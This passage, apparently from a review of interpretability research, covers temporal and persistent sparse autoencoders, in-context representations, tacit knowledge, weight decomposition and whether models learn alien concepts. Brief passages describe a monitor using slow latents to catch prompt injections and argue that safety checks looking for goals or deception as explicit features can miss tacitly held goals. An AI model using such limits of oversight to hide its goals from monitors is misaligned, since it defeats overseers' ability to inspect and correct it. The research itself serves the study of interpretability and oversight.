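Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, uses a learned attention step to estimate the predictable part from earlier tokens, then applies an ordinary SAE to the novel remainder. Only the remainder has to be sparse. On Gemma 2 2B, the method rebuilt activations about as accurately as ordinary SAEs. The predictable parts were similar for tokens within the same event of a story and less similar across events. They also reflected the correct reading of sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb. Ordinary SAE latents reflected the misleading reading.

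But the method makes it harder to get a complete list of features. The predictable part made up 74 to 81 per cent of the length of the rebuilt activations, and it can use any number of latents at once. The usual labelling procedure works for the novel part, but most of the vector has no short list of labelled features. Lubana and colleagues present the method as an example that others should improve. The method still assumes that the novel parts of different tokens are independent, and it worked poorly at a late layer of Llama.

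*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes a simpler approach, reserving some latents for high-level information and training them to have similar values on neighbouring tokens. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, instead let training decide how long each latent should last. Each latent has a state h, which it updates at every token t using its new activation a:

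hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ

Here λ is a number between 0 and 0.999 that the SAE learns separately for each latent. If the latent receives no new activation, its state halves after one token when λ is 0.5 and after about 69 tokens when λ is 0.99.

Most latents were fast, and a few were slow. A probe using only the slowest latents predicted a text's subject nearly as well as one using latents chosen using subject labels. Slow latents also helped a monitor detect prompt injections (instructions hidden in a text to hijack a model) long after the injections had appeared. With the same training budget, persistent SAEs rebuilt activations more accurately than Temporal Feature Analysis. They needed only about 16,000 extra parameters, compared with roughly a billion for Temporal Feature Analysis.

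Luo and colleagues found some persistence even without these changes. After a latent in an ordinary SAE was active, the model's later activations still had a larger component than usual along that latent's direction. This effect faded faster in artificial documents made of sentences from different sources. The independence assumption therefore biases training but doesn't prevent an ordinary SAE from learning latents that reflect lasting information.

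But lasting information and changing meaning are separate issues. A latent for "this text is about chemistry" can stay active for 500 tokens and mean the same thing throughout. In a persistent SAE, each latent still writes along a single direction, and its label is supposed to apply in every context. The new designs describe lasting information better, but a mislabeled factuality latent could still mislead researchers just as easily.

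### Structures that exist only within a prompt

A prompt can also create a structure that the model could not have learned in training. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed common words such as "apple" and "bird" at random on a square grid. They then took a random walk from neighbour to neighbour and gave Llama 3.1 8B the sequence of words along the walk. The model had to predict a word that could come next without ever seeing the grid.

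As the sequence grew, the average activations for the words arranged themselves into a grid. The researchers measured this by adding up the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words. This total was lowest shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. In a similar experiment with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their usual meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their positions in the new ring.

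Park and colleagues then placed the days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order. The usual weekday circle remained in the two directions along which the activations varied most, and the shuffled ring appeared in the next two. With enough examples, the model's predictions followed the new order. Here, the weekday circle could keep its meaning because the model used different directions for the new task.

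A dictionary trained on ordinary text is unlikely to have a latent for "top left of this particular grid". Lubana and colleagues found that such a structure showed clearly in their predictable part but only partly in ordinary SAE latents. They also replaced one word's predictable part with another's. For four of the nine words they tried, the model's predictions changed as the structure required.

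These structures may not be much use to the model outside the task that produced them. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues reproduced the grids in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B (*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, 2026). The models could usually continue a walk that was already in their own response. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to start a new response, even though the grid was just as clear in their activations.

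In a second test, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two steps below it, and the models had to apply the rule to a new word. Their accuracy was about 40 per cent on a four-by-four grid and generally lower on larger ones. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, some models scored above 75 per cent on the small grid, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" in a given context if researchers can read it but it doesn't affect the model's response. By Smith's standard, an inert representation of the grid has no meaning for the network in that context.

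### Features that form during training

Features also change during training, although the standard tool for tracking them, the crosscoder, can miss changes of meaning. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots of two Pythia models, treating the snapshots like the layers in an ordinary crosscoder. Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Their directions after that point were nearly perpendicular to their directions before it, and from then on rotated only slowly. More complex features tended to appear later. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found that Pythia 1B had latents for word endings such as "-ans" after a billion tokens of training, and that a latent for plural nouns describing people became important by four billion. But a crosscoder latent has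 a single strength across all snapshots, so it cannot follow a direction whose meaning changes. If a direction for "-ans" gradually became a direction for all plurals, the crosscoder would probably show one latent fading and another appearing.

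## Can a network know something without representing it anywhere?

Researchers who track features across layers, contexts or training steps assume that what a model knows appears somewhere in its activations. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith argues that some of this knowledge may not appear there. A model could answer questions about thousands of San Francisco coffee shops without having a feature for each one. He takes the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such knowledge tacit.

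### Where following rules has to stop

In an essay from the early 1980s, "Styles of Mental Representation", Dennett attacked the assumption that there is no computation without representation. O'Brien and Opie (1999) set out the four styles he distinguished:

- Information is explicit if the system contains a physical object, such as a string of symbols, that has a meaning and that some mechanism in the system can read.
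- It is implicit if it follows logically from something explicit. A system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears.
- It is potentially explicit if the system could work it out and write it down but hasn't done so yet.
- It is tacit if it is built into the system's basic operations.

The argument for the tacit kind is a regress. Suppose we explain someone's behaviour by saying that they consult a rule in their head. Something has to read and apply that rule. If the reader needs a second rule for applying the first, something has to read the second rule too, and so on forever. The explanation can end only with machinery that does the right thing without reading anything. Dennett credits Gilbert Ryle with seeing that there must be "a system that merely has the knowhow".

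O'Brien and Opie illustrate this with a Turing machine, a theoretical computer with a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Rules written on the tape can make one such machine imitate any other. But the head must already react to each symbol in the right way, and nothing on the tape can give it that ability.

Dennett's own example was a pocket calculator. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts it with a calculator that uses a lookup table, where "2 + 2 = 4" is an explicit entry. In an ordinary calculator, only the question, the answer and some interim results are explicit, and the knowledge of arithmetic is in the wiring. The two could give the same answer to every question in the table, so we can't distinguish them by their answers alone.

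The regress shows that every system that applies rules has some tacit knowledge, but not how much or which knowledge is tacit. The strong LRH can allow for some, since its claim is that a network's variables are atoms, and the rules that turn one layer's variables into the next layer's are in the weights anyway. The argument threatens enumerative safety only if the things researchers most want to find are tacit. Smith's examples are meant to show that they could be.

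### The knight, the search and the bacterium

A chess player probably has some mental picture of the board, but this does little to explain how the player finds a legal move, because finding one on the mental board is almost the same problem as finding one on the real board. A network could look up a stored rule about how knights move, or it could have a collection of circuits that together produce the right moves, with no feature for the rule.

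OthelloGPT probably divides the work in a similar way. Probes can read the board from its activations, and editing that board changes the predicted moves, but researchers could show this without finding a feature for the rules of Othello. Such a feature would also be hard to find, because a probe learns from examples with and without a property, and the rules are the same in every game. If a network stored the rules as a constant vector, an SAE would absorb it into its fixed offset.

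AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a single position, estimates who is winning and suggests promising moves. The search tries sequences of moves and combines the network's estimates for the positions they lead to.

A simplified search shows how the two can disagree. Suppose the network gives AlphaZero a winning chance of 0.4 after move A and 0.6 after move B. The search then considers two replies to each:

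| Move | Network's first estimate | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | Value if the opponent picks the better reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

AlphaZero plays A, although its network's first estimate favoured B. Smith took the example from a talk by Lisa Schut, who has worked on teaching AlphaZero's concepts to chess players. He accepts that one can sometimes read the relative strength of positions from the network. But he argues that if AlphaZero chose A because of a search 200 moves deep, the reasons may not be represented anywhere except at the level of the entire system.

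By Dennett's definitions, that is not quite right. The search program keeps a running average for each move it explores, so when it finishes, the comparison between A and B is explicitly recorded in the computer's memory. Until then, the comparison is only potentially explicit. Smith's example still works against feature catalogues, because the record belongs to the search program and would not appear in a complete list of the network's features. The averages also contain no reason of the kind a chess player would give, such as "B lets the opponent trap the rook".

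A bacterium doesn't have even this kind of record. Smith describes organisms as pursuing the goal of maximising their inclusive fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives pass on. They do this through many separate behaviours, without storing the goal anywhere. Smith argues that even if we deny that a bacterium has this goal, it still pursues it well. This is a problem for any safety check that looks for goals or deception only as explicit features.

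He also doubts that the distinction matters much for predicting behaviour. We can predict a calculator's answers from the rules of arithmetic without knowing whether it stores those rules. This is Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a system as if it had beliefs and goals in order to predict what it will do.

### Does a decision contain its reasons?

Smith agrees with one possible objection, that a choice must appear somewhere before the system can act on it. AlphaZero presumably has a variable for the move it has chosen, and language models have a refusal direction. But he says such a variable represents the decision, not the reasons for it.

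*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes a program for diagnosing faulty circuits that checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When the program reaches the capacitors, a programmer can infer that the power supply works, although the program may have no record of this in memory. A decision variable carries information about its causes in the same way. Someone who knows how the system works can infer from it that one of the usual causes has occurred.

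For Cummins, knowing or believing something also requires that the system can use the representation as a premise in reasoning and revise it in light of evidence. Suppose a model refuses one request because it is about bombs and another because it is about a stranger's medical records, and the refusal variable has the same value both times. A later layer that reads only this variable cannot tell the two cases apart, so the variable doesn't represent the reason. But the model may well have separate features for bombs and medical records at earlier layers, so finding a decision variable is no evidence that the reasons are tacit. To find out whether they are, researchers would have to trace what activates the variable.

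Cummins was responding to another of Dennett's examples. The designer of a chess program had complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although nothing in the program said so. Cummins describes several ways this could happen:

- The program could create the goal while running. One of its rules might be to deploy the highest-rated piece in certain circumstances, which usually arise while that piece is the queen. In a network, such a goal would appear in the activations, even if nothing in the weights were specifically about queens.
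- The order of operations could produce the tendency. The program might consider the lesser pieces first and move on if it finds no move that is aggressive enough. Few early moves are, so it reaches the queen too soon.
- The opponents could supply part of the cause. The program might use weak tactics to control the centre, which good opponents exploit in a way that draws the queen out.

The last case is the hardest for interpretability. Cummins compares it to directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy", which lead to his house only when combined with the actual streets and parked cars. Someone with only the directions couldn't work out the address, just as someone inspecting only the program couldn't find its tendency to bring the queen out early.

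Even if the program contained the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen", Cummins would deny that the program believes it should. It merely executes the instruction, just as a rubber band "executes" the rule "if pulled, stretch". The program may be stored on a disk, but a different system, the interpreter, reads it. Likewise, the software that runs a network reads its weights, but the network has no access to them as information.

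Cummins's example of appliance repair suggests one way to test the difference between tacit and explicit knowledge. A novice believes that an unplugged appliance won't start and infers that they should check the plug. An expert just checks the plug. The novice is slower but could also use the belief to stop a child from starting a machine, by unplugging it, which a system with only the expert's habit could not do. Tacit knowledge should therefore be fast to use but hard to apply to new purposes.

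This test is hard to use on a language model, which may be able both to state how knights move and to play legal knight moves. Its ability to state the rule doesn't show that it uses the same information when it plays.

Philosophers disagree about whether tacit knowledge is a form of representation. Ramsey (2007), in *Tacit representation and its problems*, argues that cognitive scientists should abandon the notion. Spitzer defends it using the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria that a representation must carry information and have the function of doing so. A calculator's circuitry carries information about how to do arithmetic, and engineers designed it for that purpose.

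The answer affects which part of the strong feature hypothesis fails. If Ramsey is right, all of a network's representations could still be directions, but a complete list of them would omit some of what the network knows. If Spitzer is right, some representations are not directions, so the strong LRH could be false too. In either case, enumerative safety would miss some of what the network knows.

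### Loop counters are explicit

Smith's loop counter would also be missing from a list of labelled features, but it isn't tacit, because the network stores the count and later steps read it. A good enough SAE would have a latent for the counter, though that latent would be hard to label, whereas it might have no latent at all for the knight's move.

Smith believes researchers have observed one kind of counter that is easier to label, a feature for the nth item in a list. The model writes a list one token per pass, so an item's position is a property of the text already written, unlike a count kept within a single pass.

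### Do language models work like AlphaZero?

Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so within one pass it can't keep searching until it finds a good answer. He uses AlphaZero as his example because it clearly shows that tacit computation is possible.

The comparison is closer when a model writes a long chain of reasoning or works as an agent, trying actions and reading the results. Its final choice then depends on many passes through the network, and the activations at the start may not represent that choice at all. But the interim results are mostly text that the model reads back, which makes them explicit in Dennett's sense. This is an advantage over a search inside the network if the text includes the steps that matter.

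Within a single pass, the calculator is a better comparison. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues traced how language models answer simple arithmetic questions. They found that the models relied mainly on a small set of neurons, each applying a narrow heuristic, rather than on a general algorithm or a memorised table. For example, a neuron might activate when a number falls in a certain range and raise the scores of a matching set of answers. Together, these heuristics explained most of the models' accuracy.

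Suppose a network is given 34 + 47. One neuron responds when the first number is between 30 and 35 and the second is between 45 and 49, and it adds a point to every answer from 75 to 84. Another responds when the last digits are 4 and 7, and it adds a point to every answer ending in 1. Only 81 gets two points. Neither neuron adds the numbers, and no variable represents the rule of addition.

This supports Smith's claim that a model can have a skill without representing the corresponding rule. It is weaker evidence against feature catalogues, because each heuristic responds to a property that people can describe, such as a range or a last digit. A catalogue could list all the heuristics, but the reader would still have to work out that together they perform addition.

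Feucht and colleagues' later work on Llama 3.1 8B found that the model reuses the same few neurons for different kinds of addition, which suggests that the neurons are also better organised than a loose collection of tricks. Much like Dennett's calculator, the model explicitly represents its inputs, interim results and answers, while its knowledge of how to add is in the weights.

### Decomposing the weights

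Interpretability researchers usually look for features first and then for the circuits that connect them. Smith suggests that this order may be wrong, and that features are sometimes only "a residue of underlying tacit computation". Researchers who find a feature for Arabic, for example, learn how the network stores the result of recognising Arabic, but not how it recognises it. The network might only detect Arabic letters, or it might also be sensitive to grammar, which would be much harder to explain.

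*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposes starting with the mechanisms instead. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), splits a network's weights into components, each meant to carry out one part of the computation. The weights store what the network learns in training, so they are a natural place to look for mechanisms.

One reader asked Smith whether someone could build a toy model in which something is only tacitly represented. A layer with four weights is enough. Let France be (1, 0), Italy (0, 1), Paris (1, 1) and Rome (1, −1), and let the layer compute

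(x, y) → (x + y, x − y)

It turns France into Paris and Italy into Rome. The activations represent France before the layer and Paris after it, but no activation represents the fact that Paris is the capital of France. That fact is in the weights, and we can isolate it by splitting the layer into two components:

(x, y) → (x, x)

(x, y) → (y, −y)

The first turns France into Paris and does nothing for Italy. The second does the reverse.

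APD looks for components that meet three conditions. They must be faithful, meaning they add up to the original weights. They should be minimal, so that the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input. Each should also be simple, involving as few directions and layers as possible. Treating each of the four weights as its own component would be faithful, but the network would then need two components for France instead of one. Keeping the whole layer as a single component would be faithful and minimal, but that component would be less simple because it does two separate jobs.

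APD finds the components by treating all the network's weights as one long list and learning several lists that add up to it. For each input, it estimates how much each component contributes to the output, then trains the top contributors to reproduce the output without the others. A component can include weights from several layers, so it can capture a mechanism that no single-layer dictionary would show in full. APD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including one that spreads its computation over two layers.

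APD was very sensitive to how many components it kept active. Its contribution estimates could also be wrong, in which case it would train the wrong components. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) addresses both problems. It splits each weight matrix into subcomponents that each read along one direction and write along one direction, like the two in the example. A learned function predicts how important each subcomponent is for a given input. Training then scales the unimportant ones by random amounts and penalises any change in the output. When the input is France, multiplying the Italy subcomponent by any number still gives Paris.

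The method recovers the mechanisms of toy models more reliably, but a real mechanism may consist of many subcomponents, which researchers have to group together. This was straightforward in the toy models because researchers already knew the correct mechanisms, but nobody knows them for a trained language model.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extends the method to transformers. The extended method recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model that continues repeated sequences, and it found subcomponents for concepts such as golf and basketball in GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million parameters. The paper also describes a related method by Chrisman and colleagues. That method splits up the gradients (how the output would respond to small changes in the weights) instead of the weights, and it allows more complex components.

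Shi and colleagues describe a more recent test on a four-layer language model. The number of components in use was stable, which is more encouraging than the results from SAEs or transcoders. But removing some supposedly unimportant components together had a drastic effect, which shows that the decomposition had missed something the model used. All these networks are far smaller than the most capable language models.

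Theory also gives a reason to count mechanisms separately from features. Shi and colleagues review a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) that, for certain families of simple logical tasks, a fixed-depth network needs wider layers to be able to compute every task in a family than to store the tasks' outputs. The number of features that fit into a layer can therefore overstate how many new features the network could compute.

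If these methods scale, they could let researchers inspect some tacit knowledge, such as the link between France and Paris or perhaps the rule for moving a knight. They would help less with a goal like the bacterium's. A decomposition might list the mechanism behind every behaviour without any component representing the goal, so researchers would have to infer the goal from what the mechanisms achieve together. If the early queen moves depend partly on how opponents respond, researchers would also have to study the games.

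## Do more capable models learn concepts that people cannot understand?

Even if researchers could isolate every variable in a network's activations and every mechanism in its weights, they might not understand what they had found. Under the monosemanticity assumption, each atom stands for something people can understand. This assumption may become less plausible as models get better at prediction, because good prediction does not require human concepts.

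During training, a language model's loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a regularity matters for one token in a thousand, and using it raises p from 0.20 to 0.25. The loss on those tokens falls by log(0.25 / 0.20), or about 0.22, so the average loss falls by about 0.0002. This small gain is the same whether or not people have a concept for the regularity. The model won't necessarily learn it, because its capacity is limited and other regularities may reduce the loss more, but a larger model has room for more of them.

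*Some thoughts on human abstractions* applies this argument to facts about the world. Some facts that people don't understand would help predict what happens next, so a good enough predictor should learn them. People couldn't train a model to report such facts from labelled examples, because they couldn't supply the labels. The post adds that predicting internet text is an odd task for a person. Some of the text is log files that nobody wrote. One common tokeniser treats "tree" and "Tree", with and without a space in front, as four unrelated tokens, but uses the same tokens for different meanings of "tree".

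### People against language models

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, compared people and models. Sixty people played a game in which they read a passage from the web one token at a time and guessed each token before seeing it. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 per cent of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56 per cent of the time on the same dataset. GPT-Neo-125M, which is less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, beat every player. Practice didn't help much. Seven people who made over 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, still scored between 26 and 32 per cent. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, so unfamiliar tokens may explain part of it.

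Language models learn to give a probability for every possible token, not just to guess the most likely one. People can't do that for 50,000 tokens, so in a second experiment 54 people saw two candidates at a time and estimated how likely each was to be the real one. A token's probability can be calculated from such comparisons because all the probabilities must add up to 1. If there were only three possible tokens, and someone thought the second was half as likely as the first and the third a quarter as likely as the first, the first would have a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57 per cent. By this method, people did worse than GPT-2 Small. The estimate is rough because it rests on 120 passages and people had to choose from 11 preset probabilities.

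Models therefore became better than people at predicting text while they were still much worse at writing it. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, whereas a predictor has to consider all the plausible ones. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that models may also have predicted better because they store more general knowledge than people do. A model that knows how often a rare surname appears in football reports will predict better than most people, but that fact is easy to understand. So these experiments show that models use regularities that people miss, but they don't show that people would find those regularities hard to understand.

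### What "cannot understand" could mean

People who worry about alien concepts may have quite different problems in mind:

| Why people don't understand the concept | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| They have no word for it | A visual feature that separates two dog breeds | Teaching |
| It is too complex to hold in mind | A prediction that depends on millions of interacting molecules | Summaries and software |
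| No person could ever grasp it | None known | Nothing |

The argument from prediction gives good reason to expect models to learn concepts that people have no names for, since the loss doesn't depend on human vocabulary. People have often lacked names for concepts they later learned. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, a student essay from the University of Chicago, imagines a modern physicist trying to explain electronics to people in the year 500. The listeners would lack the concepts, but their descendants learned them.

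The argument also gives some reason to expect concepts too complex for a person to hold in mind, because a network can combine far more variables in one step than a person can track. *Some thoughts on human abstractions* describes a person in a room with a computer that simulates every molecule in a scene to predict what a camera will record. The person understands the question, and may understand every rule in the simulation, but still has to work out from the molecules what is happening in the scene.

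Nothing about prediction implies that some concepts are impossible in principle for people to understand. This idea usually rests on analogies, such as Wittgenstein's remark that we couldn't understand a lion even if it could talk. There is also reason to doubt it for neural networks, because a network's computation consists of a finite number of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, and a person with enough time could check each step on paper. They might never understand the calculation as a whole, but that would be because it is extremely complex.

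For a safety check, it may not matter much whether a concept is impossible for people to understand or just too complex for anyone to understand in time. It matters more whether the concept is too complex or people just lack a word for it, because researchers can do something about a missing word. Some have tried to teach people concepts taken from a model.

### Olah's curve

In 2019, Evan Hubinger, in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, published a graph that Olah used to describe how the difficulty of understanding models might change as they became stronger. It has four parts:

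- Simple models are easy to understand. A linear regression, for example, has one coefficient for each input.
- Somewhat stronger models are confusing, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes.
- Models approaching human performance become clearer again as they learn crisp concepts like those people use.
- Beyond human performance, the concepts remain crisp but become increasingly alien.

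This was a conjecture. The post's evidence for the rise in the middle was Olah's experience that better models tended to have clearer concepts, as the image classifier InceptionV1 did compared with the weaker AlexNet. It gave no evidence for the final fall. Hubinger suspected that the fall would occur only if the person inspecting the model had no help, and thought that an overseer assisted by AI might still understand stronger models.

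Olah confirmed in the comments on Hubinger's post that it described his views accurately. When asked where the Go program AlphaGo Zero would sit on the curve, he said he could only speculate, but expected it to have abstractions that human players lack. He hoped people could understand them with effort, and expected later abstractions to take "more and more effort to understand". He therefore expected the curve's final fall to be gradual, as concepts first lack names and then become too complex.

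Another commenter, Daniel Filan, found the evidence weak in his review of the post. Image classifiers seemed to have concepts close to human ones, but nobody knew in detail how the networks built them, and the images that most strongly activated a neuron could be unrecognizable. Filan also pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find. People easily understand each other's concepts, for example, but neuroscientists can't read those concepts from the brain's wiring.

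Superposition is another possible explanation for the confusing part of the curve. A small model's concepts could be clear even if its neurons look muddled, and a better tool could then make the same model easier to understand. This also complicates the evidence for the rise. Templeton and colleagues found many clear latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they used a new method as well as a much stronger model than those Olah had studied in 2019. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to apply the same method to models of very different strengths. In one small comparison of this kind, Lampinen and colleagues found that their factuality direction was least stable in the largest of three Gemma models, which counts against the rise.

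The curve also needs a definition of human performance. If it means skill at next-token prediction, GPT-2 Small was already past the peak in 2019, yet its neurons are not crisp. Shlegeris and colleagues connect their result to the curve and point out that existing models are already superhuman at the task they are trained on. If human performance means something broader, there may be no single peak, because a model can be far ahead of people in one subject and behind them in another.

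The answer may also depend on the kind of concept. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that concepts for things people perceive, such as dogs and chairs, will probably stay familiar, because there may be no better way to predict what counts as a dog than to use the features people use. It predicts that concepts in physics and mathematics will change, as they have throughout human history, and that models will invent specialised concepts for particular tasks, as people invented "pawn" for chess.

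### Do a chess model's later layers lose human concepts?

Chess is a good place to look for the final fall because players have named many strategic ideas and computers play far better than people. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter, 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. They tested six concepts, including control of the centre, open files and knight outposts (squares where a knight is well placed and hard for enemy pawns to drive away).

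The positions for ordinary chess came from a standard test suite, in which experts had labelled 1,500 positions by concept. The researchers also made a set of 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start so that memorised openings are useless. They trained three kinds of probe on the activations at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15:

- One looks for a direction, using as few neurons as possible, along which positions with the concept score higher than positions without it.
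- Another is a logistic regression, which also finds a direction but returns a probability.
- The last is a small neural network that reads the activations of all 79 tokens, whereas the other two read only the token the model uses to evaluate a move.

The best probes were right about 80 to 85 per cent of the time in the early layers. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent, which is little better than guessing between two equally common answers. Accuracy also fell when the researchers trained probes on ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960. These are the results for knight outposts:

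| Probe | Tested on ordinary chess | Tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction with few neurons | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Small network reading all tokens | 62.3% | 53.1% |

Lomasov and colleagues probed the model for six human concepts and found them less often in later layers. They conclude that the model starts with human concepts and drifts towards alien ones, and that the representations that win games differ from those that match human thinking. The results don't establish this, because the study did not find any alien concepts replacing the human ones. The later layers have to turn a description of the board into an evaluation of a move. Once the model has used the fact that a knight has an outpost, it may no longer need to store it, and what remains could be as simple as a judgment that the move is good.

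The information may also have moved to other tokens, where two of the probes would miss it because they read only one token. The small network was meant to cover this possibility, but it did worse than the logistic regression at the same task. With suitable settings it could copy the logistic regression exactly, so its low scores must partly reflect difficulty in training it and are weak evidence that a concept is absent.

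High accuracy in the early layers is also hard to interpret, because those layers are close to the raw description of the board, and a simple predictor that saw only that description might also do well. Comparing the probes with such a predictor, as Garg does, would help. The drop on Chess960 could also reflect the model's much weaker play in that variant. With only 40 Chess960 positions for each concept, chance alone could shift the scores by several percentage points.

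Above all, Olah's curve compares weaker and stronger models, whereas this experiment compares the layers of one model. A better test would be to train chess models of increasing strength and look for human concepts at every layer and token in each. Finding the concepts in the mid-strength models but not in the strongest would be much better evidence for the curve's final fall.

### Why different minds might share concepts

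The main theoretical argument against models learning concepts that people cannot understand is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). Most of the detail in a physical system has no effect far away from it. The information that does matter at a distance fits into a short summary, and Wentworth proposes that such summaries are the concepts people use. If so, many different kinds of mind should learn roughly the same concepts, because the world determines which summaries are useful.

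In a container of gas, the temperature of one part is useful for predicting a distant part, while the exact positions of its molecules are almost useless. Any mind that predicts one part from another therefore has a reason to learn the concept of temperature, however its brain or network is built.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a formal version of part of this in *Natural Latents*. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, A and B. Each variable accounts for everything the two observations have in common, so once we know either variable, also knowing X₁ doesn't help us predict X₂. Alice's variable is a "natural latent" if we can also work it out from either observation alone. They prove that A is then a function of B, so Bob has all the information he needs to translate Alice's concept into his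 own terms.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that someone knew B but was still unsure about A. They could learn A from X₁, and because X₂ also determines A, they would learn something new about X₂. But by assumption, X₁ gives no further information about X₂ once B is known, so B must determine A. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could choose X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if her variable follows from each of them. Both results still hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

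In the gas example, X₁ and X₂ are the molecules in two distant parts of the container, and the temperature meets both conditions. But many pairs of observations have no natural latent. For example, two coins might agree 75 per cent of the time but still be able to land in any combination. The coins are related, but nobody can work out any shared variable with certainty from one coin alone.

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, while the worry about alien concepts is mainly about models that predict better than people. If Alice is a model that can predict X₂ from X₁ and Bob is a person who can't, the guarantee no longer holds. It can still apply to the parts of the world that both predict equally well, but even there the translation may be too complex for a person to follow. The theorem is therefore an argument against concepts that people could never express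 in their own terms, and has little bearing on concepts too complex to hold in mind.

*Natural Abstractions*, a review and critique of Wentworth's research programme, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from his mathematical account of what those abstractions are. Systems could learn similar abstractions for another reason, such as similar training data, even if his mathematics didn't describe those abstractions.

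### Does human text keep the concepts human?

Learning human concepts helps language models predict their training text, because people wrote most of it. For example, a model can better predict what someone will write about a tree if it has learned what people call a tree.

*Some thoughts on human abstractions* accepts this but argues that it is less reassuring than it seems. People decide whether something is a tree by a process that a good fake can fool. A model that predicts people's judgements needs to represent this process, including its mistakes. It may also represent what is really there, possibly in quite different terms. If so, a "tree" latent that researchers found would represent human judgements, while the model would use other variables to predict the world.

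A commenter objected that models that act in the world and receive human feedback would have to connect human concepts to real things. The reply was that the feedback comes from the same fallible process. For example, someone who asks a model to cut down a tree might be satisfied with a papier-mâché replacement. The post says a more hopeful outcome is possible, in which the real category is useful to the model or easy to translate from its other concepts. But it expects human and model concepts to diverge as models become more capable.

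Finding familiar concepts in a language model is good evidence that it represents them, but does little to rule out others. To learn which concepts the model relies on, researchers would need to test it on cases that people misjudge, such as a convincing fake tree, and check which representation controls its predictions.

### Are different networks converging?

If the world determines which concepts are useful, networks with different designs and training data should come to resemble one another. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks do converge as they improve, even when one models images and another models text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their original test used 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. For each image, they found the ten images that a vision model placed closest to it and the ten captions that a language model placed closest to its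 caption. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to the same ten images. Three matches out of ten gave a score of 0.3. Stronger language models had higher average scores.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that many such scores rise with model size even when there is no real similarity. Measures that use all the distances or correlations at once give unrelated activations a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so two 12-layer models have 144 chances of a lucky match and two 24-layer models have 576.

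To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between images and captions many times and measured how high the best score would be by chance. After the correction, the trend in most measures of overall similarity largely disappeared. Models still placed the same items near each other, but at different distances.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that this comparison had changed two things at once, because the measure of neighbours was local and ignored distances, while the other measures were overall ones that depended on distances. The paper therefore introduced an overall measure that also ignores distances. It connects all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of links, then counts the links that the two models share. Agreement on these links also survived the correction and generally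 rose with model strength.

They then gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that depended on how well the two distances matched:

weight = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the distances in the two models, after rescaling, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If one distance is 10 per cent longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1 but less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01. As the test became stricter, agreement weakened and depended less on model strength, both for neighbours and for the overall links. Models seem to be converging on which things are related, but much less on exact geometry.

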